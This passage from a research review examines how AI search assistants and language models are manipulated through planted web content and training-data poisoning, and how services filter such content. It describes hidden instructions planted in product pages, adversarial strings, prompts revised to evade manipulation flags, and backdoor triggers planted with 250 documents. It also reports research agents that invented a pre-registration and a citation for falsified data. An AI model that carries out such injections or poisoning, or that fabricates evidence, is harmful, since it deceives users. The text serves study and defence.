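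They repeated part of the test on Perplexity, a commercial service, and also had GPT-3.5 rate how prominent each page was in the answer:

| Change to the page | Share of answer, GPT-3.5-turbo | Rated prominence, GPT-3.5-turbo | Share of answer, Perplexity | Rated prominence, Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
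| Statistics added | 25.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that keyword stuffing fails. On Perplexity, it cut the page's share of the answer, measured by word count, by about 9%. But it also raised the page's rated prominence by 14%, which they don't discuss. The ratings are the weaker measure because they come from a model whose scores the researchers had to rescale to make comparable. Stuffing one page therefore seems to reduce the space it gets, but its effect on how important the page looks is unclear.

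Quotations and statistics seem to work because they give the model something specific to put in the answer. They don't have to be informative. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade to an article about robots and work. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

When the researchers rewrote all five pages at once, the lowest-ranked page benefited most. Adding citations raised its visibility by 115.1% and reduced the top-ranked page's visibility by 30.3%. The researchers present this as a benefit to small websites, but it would equally help a planted article that barely ranked among the five.

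Marketers often quote the paper's finding that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. That is a relative gain; the score rose from 19.3 to 27.2, or about eight percentage points. Martinez rejects the figure as a general claim because it is the maximum on one metric in one set-up.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested such rewrites across several tasks and subjects and found most of them largely ineffective. Raising a page's position in the model's context, as traditional search optimisation does, worked significantly better. The overall gains from the rewrites also shrank as more pages used them. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because if five pages share one answer and all five become more quotable, their average share is still 20%.

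### The shopping study

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, tested whether rewriting a product's description moves it up a language model's ranking. They took 13,746 requests for advice from a Reddit forum about durable goods, turned them into questions a person might ask a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. A language model ranked the ten. They then rewrote one listing, chosen at random and without reference to the question, and had the model rank them again. They did this for 2,000 questions with five ranking models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

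Most of the usual advice failed when the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the listings according to fifteen rules of thumb. Only four of the rules did at least as well as a one-sentence request to make the description rank higher, which itself had almost no effect. When GPT-5 did the ranking, an authoritative tone lowered a listing by 1.4 places. An advertising style lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the model.

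Bagga and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly revise each rule based on the rankings that rule produced. The fifteen rules were very different at first but became similar through revision. The revised rules called for text that matches how buyers phrase their searches, includes relevant keywords and synonyms, is easy to scan and keeps to the facts. Keywords were therefore part of what worked, but as ordinary vocabulary rather than padding.

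Averaged over the five ranking models, the best of the revised rules moved a listing up by only about 0.3 of a place. Giving the one-sentence request to GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 moved it up by about 0.6, so a seller would have gained more by using a stronger writing model than by searching for better rules.

The study also tested fourteen kinds of manipulation, including repeated category keywords, invented reviews, fake awards and hidden commands. The researchers told the ranking models to demote manipulative descriptions and list any that looked questionable. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, and the kinds of text that were flagged more often ranked worse. The researchers then had a model revise four of their prompts so that the resulting listings would rank well without being flagged. One of these prompts originally asked for extreme superlatives. The models flagged every listing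 it produced, and the listings fell 4.14 places with GPT-5. The revised version asked for sober, factual-sounding prose. The models flagged fewer than 8% of its listings, which rose 0.52 places with GPT-5.

Bagga and colleagues infer from this that gains in ranking reflect better content and not manipulation, but their test doesn't establish that. The ranking models were given only the text of the listings, so they could assess whether a description sounded exaggerated but not whether it was true. Volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the originals, and the rewrites scored 91.1 out of 100 for faithfulness, but these came from an honest prompt and not from the revised attacks. The experiment does show that a shopping assistant can rank a product lower when its description sounds like an advertisement. A vendor can respond by writing more soberly, and many planted articles already imitate neutral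 reviews.

### Why stuffing helps retrieval more than the answer

Words from the question raise a page's retrieval score even if they add no information. To write the answer, the model needs names, claims and reasons. A fourth mention of "sleep tracking" adds none of these and makes the page longer and harder to quote. In an extreme case from PoisonedRAG, text that just copied the question filled every retrieval slot but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time.

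The GEO experiment couldn't show any benefit in retrieval because it began with pages that Google had already selected. The shopping study has the same limit, and *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes fixed sets of pages as the standard way to compare GEO methods. According to *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), *SAGEO Arena* found that the gains from rewriting a page for the answer can be lost earlier, in retrieval or reranking.

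What a seller repeats also matters. Stuffing a page repeats keywords, while the tables in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues repeated a complete statement. A campaign of many articles can do both without making any article look odd. Each article uses the theme often enough to match a question and adds another copy of the claim that the product is good at it. That explains how stuffing can lower a single page's share of an answer while a stuffing campaign still gets its product recommended, though no experiment has compared the two in a crowded product category.

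### Tricks that supply no evidence

Some attacks work without trying to persuade the model. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) added a string of characters to the description of an invented coffee machine. The string looks like gibberish to a person, but an algorithm produced it by changing it piece by piece and keeping the changes that made an open model such as Llama-2 more likely to list that machine first.

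The machine cost $199, and the shopper had asked for an affordable one, so the model almost never recommended it. After the researchers optimised a string of text for 100 rounds, the machine came first. But when they shuffled the order of the ten products, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of tests, until they also optimised it for shuffled lists. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the companies behind most commercial services keep secret. Filters that look for unpredictable text can catch such strings.

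Nestaas and colleagues tested live services with readable text instead. They set up web pages for invented products, hid instructions on some of the pages, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose among the invented cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The hidden text raised the share of answers recommending the invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The questions named the researchers' website, so the model was certain to receive the pages.

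They then let several sellers attack at once and found a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each party gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if everyone does it. A seller was recommended more often after adding hidden instructions, however many rivals were already using them. But when all the sellers used them, each was recommended less often than if none had. Honest rewriting caused a milder version of this problem in *C-SEO Bench*, where the gains only shrank.

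Both studies are from the early days of AI search. Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections. By 2026, hidden commands almost never worked in tests by Chen and colleagues. Planted reviews did much better in the same tests, probably because a model needs claims about products to answer the question, so developers can't train it to ignore them. They can train it to ignore commands in web pages, since ordinary web pages have no reason to contain them.

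### Whether research agents check their sources

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) used scientific data to test whether a strong model with time to investigate would find out where its evidence came from. This addresses the objection that the earlier experiments used weak models answering in a hurry. The study used three research agents that were leading systems at the time and could search the internet and analyse data: Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7; OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5; and Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

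The researchers took public datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made two altered copies of each. One supported a conclusion more strongly than the real data did, and the other contradicted that conclusion. They also added a file with a misleading description of the data. They placed one copy at a time on a platform where scientists share data, such as GitHub or Kaggle, and asked the agents to research the subject. The requests never mentioned a dataset. The researchers used private storage to keep the false data off the public internet, and adjusted the search results so that the data looked public to the agents.

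The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In 49.6% of all runs, the final report repeated the false findings with no caveat. The rate was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. False findings in either direction worked about equally well, so the agents weren't simply accepting conclusions they already favoured.

The agents noticed a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%). They attributed it to an error in method in 23 of those runs and identified deliberate manipulation in the other four.

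Some of the individual failures are more worrying than the totals. One agent claimed that the false study had been pre-registered, meaning its plan was published in advance, but nothing in the files supported this. Another said that a peer-reviewed paper cited the altered data, when the paper cited only the original. Agents that found both versions sometimes criticised the genuine one, drawing on complaints in the attacker's description. Extra research had given them more material to defend the false result.

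Asking for the most critical work reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%. But the share of runs in which the agent flagged a problem hardly changed, at 3.3% for the simplest requests and 6.0% for the most demanding. Much of the improvement came from agents that never downloaded the altered data or dropped it because it didn't suit their chosen method.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences. Telling the agents to behave like honest, statistically rigorous scientists reduced the attacker's complete successes to 16.7%. A fixed audit reduced them to zero. The agents had to look for papers that cite the dataset, check signs of its reputation, search for statistical oddities, compare it with related data and consider whether somebody had tampered with it. Under the audit, the agents flagged the altered data in 77.3% of runs, but the attack still partly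 succeeded in 8.7%. In three cases the agents also advised against using a genuine dataset.

The study used only one false source per run, rather than several that agreed, and chose subjects on which researchers dispute the evidence. The agents were told to start with a search tool that covered the altered data, so the retrieval rate may be higher than it would be in practice. A language model scored the reports, though it agreed closely with a person on the 10% that the researchers checked by hand. Even with these limitations, the results count against the claim that a capable agent will check its sources without being told to. The audit showed that these agents could check their sources, but they mostly didn't.

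Such an audit is less certain to work for products. The most informative check was whether a dataset was consistent with others on the same subject. For an established kind of wristband, an agent could compare a claim about accuracy with independent tests. In a data void, the agent may have only the vendor's own articles to compare the claim with, and those will all be consistent.

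## Associations learned during training

An assistant can also recommend a product without reading any web page. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, but the model never searched. Such an answer can still reflect articles posted before the developer collected the model's training data.

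### From a web page to the model's parameters

Developers begin with a crawl, in which software downloads web pages in bulk. They extract the plain text, remove duplicates and pages that look poor, and use the rest for *pretraining*. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

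where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that really come next.

Suppose 2% of the training texts that contain "the best wristband for tracking sleep is the" continue with "Apollo-9". A model that learned only from this phrase would minimise its loss by giving "Apollo-9" a probability of 2%. More articles with the same pairing would raise that probability, and more articles praising other brands would lower it. Real models also generalise between differently worded sentences, so articles can strengthen the association without using the exact phrase.

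Much of what people post never gets this far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left on other people's web pages. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training datasets. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, then applied the filters that the developers of an open model use. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

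P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. The first factor doesn't apply to a vendor that publishes its own articles, because it doesn't need a comment section, but the crawler still has to find the articles. The filters also discarded non-English text, so the result is weak evidence about the training data for Doubao or Qwen.

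### Facts and the names that appear with them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic evidence that co-occurrence matters. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

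Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the earlier, higher accuracy.

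When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. Deleting the documents therefore removed statements of the fact as well as pairs of names, so the result doesn't show that putting two names side by side is enough. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied a related error, in which a model replaces the correct answer with a word that often appears with the subject. Both studies used models that are now several generations old and tested them on facts, not recommendations.

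### The brands that models prefer

Newer work suggests that a brand can be mentioned often without being recommended. Parikh asked 102 models short questions. When asked to name a running-shoe brand, they usually said Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they usually chose Brooks. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox and from Walmart to Aldi.

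To find out where the change comes from, he examined three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining had already linked some of the recommended brands to advice. The pretrained version of one model, Tulu 3, completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. It completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20.

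The next stage, which trains the models on example answers, mostly didn't change their choices. The stage after, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended brand over the best-known one. But when Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs used for one of the models, he found only three in which the answer marked as better named the recommended brand. He suspects that the preference comes from the AI models that judged the answers, but he hasn't shown this.

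A seller's published articles can enter pretraining, but a later stage can change the recommendation using data that the seller can't influence by posting on the web. The three models all come from one laboratory, though, and one of them gave a different result when Parikh sampled its answers instead of measuring probabilities, with the change coming after DPO.

Other studies have found broader preferences. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) used more than 2,000 questions and found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and culture, while DeepSeek was more balanced. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a similar preference for popular answers to multiple-choice questions across 22 models.

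Chu and Hou (2026) found in *Incumbent Advantage* that known brands won almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but that this advantage disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality. If this holds in AI search, a learned preference for known brands acts mainly as a tiebreaker, and an unknown seller can overcome it by supplying pages that claim, truthfully or not, better battery life or more accurate readings.

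### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, aiming to make each one write gibberish after a particular string of characters, called a *trigger*, and behave normally otherwise. Each planted document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

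Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, while 100 weren't enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow.

The loss formula shows why 250 articles that teach a model to produce gibberish after a unique trigger might not be enough to make it prefer a wristband. The trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so gibberish follows it every time, however much other text the developer adds. A product preference, however, has to compete with existing text. If 20,000 ordinary texts recommend other wristbands for tracking sleep, adding 250 articles that recommend the Apollo-9 gives it only 250 / 20,250, or about 1.2%, of the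 recommendations. This example simplifies how models learn.

Making a model produce nonsense after a trigger is also much easier than giving it a useful product preference. The preference has to appear across thousands of ordinary questions, but the trigger only has to work on a string that no shopper would type by accident. Nonsense also requires no coherent claim. Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, but that still depends on a rare string. They placed the documents directly in the training data and did not test whether the triggers would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

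Promotional wristband reviews are readable, so they are harder to filter out than pages of random tokens. An invented name like Apollo-9 resembles a trigger because it appears only in the planted articles. A few hundred of these articles might therefore teach a model what the Apollo-9 supposedly does, so that it could answer questions that mention the band by name. Getting the model to bring up the Apollo-9 when someone asks about wristbands in general would be much harder.

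### Preferences planted in small models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang of the Cornell study) ran one of two experiments that tested product preferences directly. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they planted invented conversations in the pre-training data in which an assistant always preferred one brand, such as HP printers over Epson. They used 50 product comparisons and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and tested wordings that the models hadn't seen in training. The preferences appeared without a trigger and remained measurable after both example-based training and DPO.

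However, the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens for every trillion. The 466,357 promotional articles that Tang and colleagues counted would supply less than half of that billion, assuming that each contained 1,000 tokens and that all of them passed the filters. Those articles were also spread over many clients.

Graf and colleagues used smaller amounts, from 0.1% down to 0.001%, and included text that didn't look like a conversation with an assistant. They trained models to favour one of two companies, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured which company the models assigned a higher probability in a favourable sentence. The planted text shifted the preference, but training on example answers then removed much of the effect. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in the two largest.

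If that trend continues, commercial models would keep very little, since they are far larger than the largest model in this experiment, which had 1.3 billion parameters. But the trend may not continue, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither study shows whether an attacker needs a fixed number of articles or a fixed share of the data to create a preference.

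### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim of a real campaign to influence AI models concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) then reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They wrote that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

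NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. According to a copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. UNITED24 Media reports that 56 of the responses linked to Pravda pages.

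As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows what he hoped to achieve, but not that Pravda's operators shared his plan or that it worked.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about obscure details found only in Pravda stories. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda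 site, including four that used the link to support the claim.

All 34 Pravda links came from NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none from the questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links for every kind of question, so the chatbots were probably filling data voids with whatever sources they found. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, and for using questions designed to get around safety filters.

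The 33% and 5% figures measure different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated malicious users, while Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and requested sources. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and the two studies used some different stories. The Harvard figure of 5% is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, though 13 questions are too few to show how common the problem is. A University of Technology Sydney (2025) article describes an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories.

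Lawfare points out that data voids and deliberate manipulation can also work together. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill some voids, whether or not they mean to. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but think it unlikely here because Pravda also copies material on well-covered subjects. This copying is weak evidence against grooming, since a network that copies everything doesn't need to choose its targets.

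Gemini produced 14 of the study's 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda. The data void explanation depends mainly on links to Pravda, most of which came from Copilot. Gemini may have guessed, used pages it didn't cite, or repeated something from its training data, but the study's data can't show which.

Neither side tested the effect of training separately from retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that Pravda had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. Links to recent Pravda pages are evidence of retrieval, but an answer without them could still reflect training, because a model can repeat a learned claim without citing anything. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes a plausible indirect route into training, since Wikipedia editors had cited Pravda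 pages and developers commonly train on Wikipedia, but it doesn't show that this changed a model.

### How to separate the two routes

Three tests help to show whether a claim reached an answer through search or through training:

| Test | Result that points to retrieval | Result that points to training | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | The claim disappears | The claim remains | The model may guess correctly |
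| Compare dates | The claim appears within hours or days of publication | The claim first appears, without search, in a model trained after publication | Developers may update a model without saying so |
| Remove the pages | The claim fades from the answers | The claim remains in answers given without search | The service may keep stored copies, or other sites may repeat the claim |

Some answers appear too soon after a page is published for training to be a likely explanation. Schneier (2026) titled a post about Germain's hot-dog page *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots repeated the page's ranking within 24 hours. Developers don't normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the model in a day, so the page almost certainly reached the answers through search. The same applies to the first Apollo-9 test, where the answer appeared two hours after publication.

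The results of removing content take longer to interpret because a service may keep citing a stored copy, as Doubao seems to have done after Liu and colleagues deleted their articles. A tester would have to turn search off or wait for that copy to expire.

Switching search off requires a setting that really prevents it, because the Claude test shows that an assistant with access to search may not use it. An answer without search can also name a real brand for reasons unrelated to a campaign. A careful test would therefore compare models trained before and after the campaign, and include a similar brand that didn't run one:

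effect = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

A is the share of answers that name the promoted brand, and B is the share that name the comparison brand, both measured with search off. If A rises from 2% to 9% and B rises from 3% to 5%, the estimated effect is 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points. Ideally the two models would otherwise be alike, because Parikh's results show that a change in later training can also shift brand preferences. An invented phrase such as "black-hole-level battery life" would make the test much more convincing.

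### How to correct each kind of error

A search company can correct a retrieval error without changing the model by excluding the planted pages from results. This is harder when other sites carry the same claim. NewsGuard, quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*, notes that blocking Pravda's addresses would leave the original Russian sources available, and that the network keeps adding new addresses. Accurate pages can also help by filling the data void, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

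A developer can remove the text that taught a model an association from the next training dataset, but that only helps the next model. Training the existing model further on clean text may weaken the association. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, this slowly weakened the trigger that switched the model to German, though how much depended on how they had planted it. Retrieval can also compensate for what a model learned badly. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made it less dependent on its training data. This doesn't help users whose assistant doesn't search.

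The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. Lian Yunbo warned in Beijing Youth Daily of a "synthetic consensus", in which AI-generated promotions spread online, where later models retrieve, cite and train on them. A developer would then have to trace copies of a claim as well as the original articles.

### Whether a commercial campaign has worked this way

Nobody has publicly shown that a commercial campaign changed a model's recommendations through its training data. The experiments that planted preferences added text directly to the training datasets of small models, and the successful demonstrations with real or invented products relied on search.

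The road-bike brand that Wenxin called the "king" would be a good test case. It was named in 1,185 articles, well over 250 documents, but at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.00012% of a trillion-token dataset, roughly an eighth of the smallest share that Graf and colleagues tested. The references behind Wenxin's answers also make search a simpler explanation than training. If a version of Wenxin trained after 2024 used the phrase "one king and four queens" with search switched off, and an earlier version didn't, that would be the first good evidence of a commercial effect through training.

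## Filtering manipulated sources before the model reads them

A search company can try to remove planted pages while it selects or reranks candidates, so that the model never reads them. Search engines have filtered spam this way for decades. AI search benefits from some of that filtering because many services send their queries to an existing search engine.

### What the existing filters stop

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traditional search spam still works on AI search. Later papers cite its finding that AI search blocks 98.2% of such spam at retrieval.

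The researchers searched Google for 11,800 terms, some related to illegal goods and some taken from lists of trending searches, and saved the top 50 results for each. They used classifiers to find pages that relied on one of five tactics, and kept 200 examples of each:

- *Keyword stuffing* packs a page with popular search terms.
- A *link farm* is a network of poor sites that link to one another to look important.
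- *Cloaking* shows one page to the search engine's crawler and a different one to visitors.
- *Redirection* exploits a weakness in a reputable site to send its visitors to the promoted page.
- *Semantic confusion* mixes an illicit advertisement into legitimate text copied from elsewhere.

They then entered each search term three times into each of nine AI search systems. Four were commercial services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and five were open-source programs.

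| Stage | What counts as a block | Average block rate among pages that reached the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | The system doesn't search | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | The system searches but doesn't retrieve the page | 98.2% |
| Writing the answer | The system retrieves the page but doesn't cite it | 85.2% |

Together these rates leave

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022

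or about two citations for every 1,000 attempts. No system cited a keyword-stuffed page. Semantic confusion got furthest, and Komo, the weakest service, cited about 4.5% of those pages. Some of them may not have been spam, since a hand check of 100 pages flagged by that classifier confirmed only 77.

The 98.2% doesn't show how much spam AI search recognises, because the study has no comparable figure for honest pages. The spam came from anywhere in Google's top 50, and an AI service may retrieve far fewer pages than that. If a service simply took Google's first ten results, and the spam was spread evenly over the 50, it would leave out 80% of the spam without any filter. The average also only works out if ChatGPT and Gemini, which don't reveal which pages they retrieve, both count as 100%. This makes little difference, because the other seven systems average 97.7%.

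Rewriting the query also explains much of the effect. When Chen and colleagues put the systems' rewritten queries back into Google, 98.16% of them failed to return the original spam page. These pages ranked for one exact phrase, so a small change in wording was enough to remove them from the results. A readable article about wristbands ranks for many wordings, so it doesn't have this weakness.

The models also filtered out some spam when they chose which sources to cite. Illegal pages made up 4.89% of the sources that the systems retrieved and 0.92% of those they cited. The models dropped these pages partly because the content was illicit, which would not be a reason to drop a manipulated review of a legal product such as a smart wristband.

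The researchers then tested tactics designed for AI search on 450 websites they had created, each promoting a different invented brand of the same product. They divided the sites into nine equal groups and left one untreated. If the treatments made no difference, each group would supply about 11% of the test pages that a system retrieved. Sites with paragraphs half the usual length supplied 28% of the test pages retrieved by Perplexity and 65% of those retrieved by GPT Researcher. Stuffing sites with the systems' likely rewrites of user queries directly counters the protection that rewriting gives, and these sites supplied at least twice as many retrieved pages as untreated sites in four of the seven systems in the experiment.

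This experiment doesn't quite show that the newer tactics get through where older spam fails, though Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite it as evidence of that. The researchers told each system to search only their own domain, so the test sites competed only with one another and never had to get past a normal search. The percentages are also shares of the successes, so they don't measure how often a tactic would work on the open web.

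### Signals in the text

To catch planted articles that read normally, a service needs other signals. Some come from the text itself.

**Unusual wording.** For a text of L tokens, perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that the Cornell researchers used, is

PPL = exp[−(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ log p(xₗ | x₁, …, xₗ₋₁)]

where the sum runs from the second token to the last. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of gibberish score far higher, so a filter with an upper limit can remove them. Fluent machine-written text scores low because language models produce the kind of text that language models predict.

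Li and colleagues found that a perplexity filter works badly on pages that a language model has rewritten to attract citations. They set the limit so that 99% of a sample of 120 honest pages would pass. The filter then flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5%), almost twice the rate. The test reused the same honest pages with seven different rewrites, so the 252 are probably 36 pages counted seven times. High-perplexity honest pages might include specification tables, forum slang and the writing of people who are not fluent in the language.

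**Keyword density** is the share of a page's words taken up by a keyword. A page of 400 words that uses "wristband" 40 times has a density of 10%, which a simple limit would catch. An article of 800 words that uses the two-word phrase "sleep tracking" four times has a density of 1%. If a vendor publishes 50 such articles, the phrase appears 200 times, but every page looks ordinary. A strict limit would also remove honest pages that have to repeat a word, such as a comparison of twelve wristbands or a glossary.

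A second condition can reduce these mistakes. Chen and colleagues used a classifier that flagged a page for keyword stuffing only if it contained at least ten trending search terms and its site had at least 100 spam pages. Even so, 11 of the 100 flagged pages they checked were not keyword stuffing.

**Near-duplicate text.** A common method splits each page into every run of, say, three consecutive words and compares the two sets of runs:

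J(A, B) = (runs that appear in both pages) / (runs that appear in at least one)

The sentence "The Apollo-9 gives the most accurate sleep readings we tested" contains eight runs of three consecutive words. Changing "accurate" to "reliable" alters three of them. The two versions then share five of eleven distinct runs, a score of 0.45, which would look suspicious across a whole article. But "In our tests, no band measured sleep more precisely than the Apollo-9" makes the same claim and scores zero against the original. A language model can rewrite an entire article this thoroughly at almost no cost.

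Comparing embeddings would catch the paraphrase, since the two sentences have nearly the same meaning. But honest reviews of a good product also have nearly the same meaning. Even exact copies are often legitimate, because newspapers print the same agency report and shops use the manufacturer's description.

### Signals from the publisher and the date

A paid campaign may be easier to detect from its accounts and posting times than from its text. The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought appeared within half an hour of one another, on accounts with unrelated histories. The researchers therefore suggest looking for sudden changes of topic, posts that appear at nearly the same time on several platforms, near-duplicates, and new pages that AI search cites unusually quickly.

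A vendor can't hide a cluster of posts by improving the writing, but it can spread the posts over several weeks. It can also build a long, consistent history for each account with cheap machine-written text before selling space on it. Honest publishers leave similar traces. When a manufacturer lifts an embargo on reviews, dozens of real reviewers publish within the hour, and a freelance writer may change subject every week. Liu and colleagues say that nobody should label a single page as paid promotion without outside evidence, and that their signals are useful mainly for deciding what to review first. They didn't test the signals, so the detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

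Different companies also hold different signals. A publishing platform can see who logs in to an account and when, and an AI service can see which posts it cites, but usually neither can see the other's records. Baidu and ByteDance could in principle combine the two kinds of record, because each owns both an assistant and a publishing platform that the assistant often cites.

A service that finds a campaign should be careful about demoting the brand that the campaign promotes, because a company could buy fake praise for a rival to get it demoted. Nestaas and colleagues note that traditional search optimisation had no clear technique for pushing down a competitor's page, other than removing links to it. Demoting every brand that receives a burst of similar praise would create one. The service can avoid this by demoting the suspicious pages instead.

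*Domain reputation* scores the site that hosts a page, often by its popularity or the links it receives. It works against newly registered sites set up for one campaign, however well written their pages are. It does little against a planted article on Sohu or Reddit, which benefits from the reputation of the whole site. It also removes honest pages from new companies, specialist blogs and small local publications.

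*Page age* filters could stop the fastest campaigns. A rule that excluded posts less than a week old would have prevented Doubao from citing the vendor's article on the day it appeared. But it would also exclude a new product recall or a review of a wristband that went on sale yesterday, and a vendor could get around it by waiting a week or adding a comment to an old thread. A service should also not rely on the date printed on the page, which is easier to fake than the date when the crawler first collected the text. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, pages with fake update notices had an attack success rate of 59.4%, slightly above the average.

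### Paired rewrites and general safety filters

AI companies already use *safety filters*, models that screen text for harmful content. Counter-GEO-Bench tested whether these filters can also stop planted misinformation. Its main innovation is to give each filter an honest and a dishonest version of the same page.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one source twice for each question. The honest rewrite could change the structure and tone but couldn't add, remove or alter facts. The distorting rewrite had to state one false claim in at least three places, with support such as invented experts, studies or customer reviews. A useful filter would block only the distorting rewrite, while a filter that reacts to polished writing would block both.

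Zheng and colleagues kept a question only if both versions passed their quality checks. This left 250 of 1,000 questions, and a manual check removed three more. They then gave the distorting page and four unaltered pages to the test pipeline described earlier, where Gemma-4, Qwen-3.5 or Llama-4-Scout wrote the answer.

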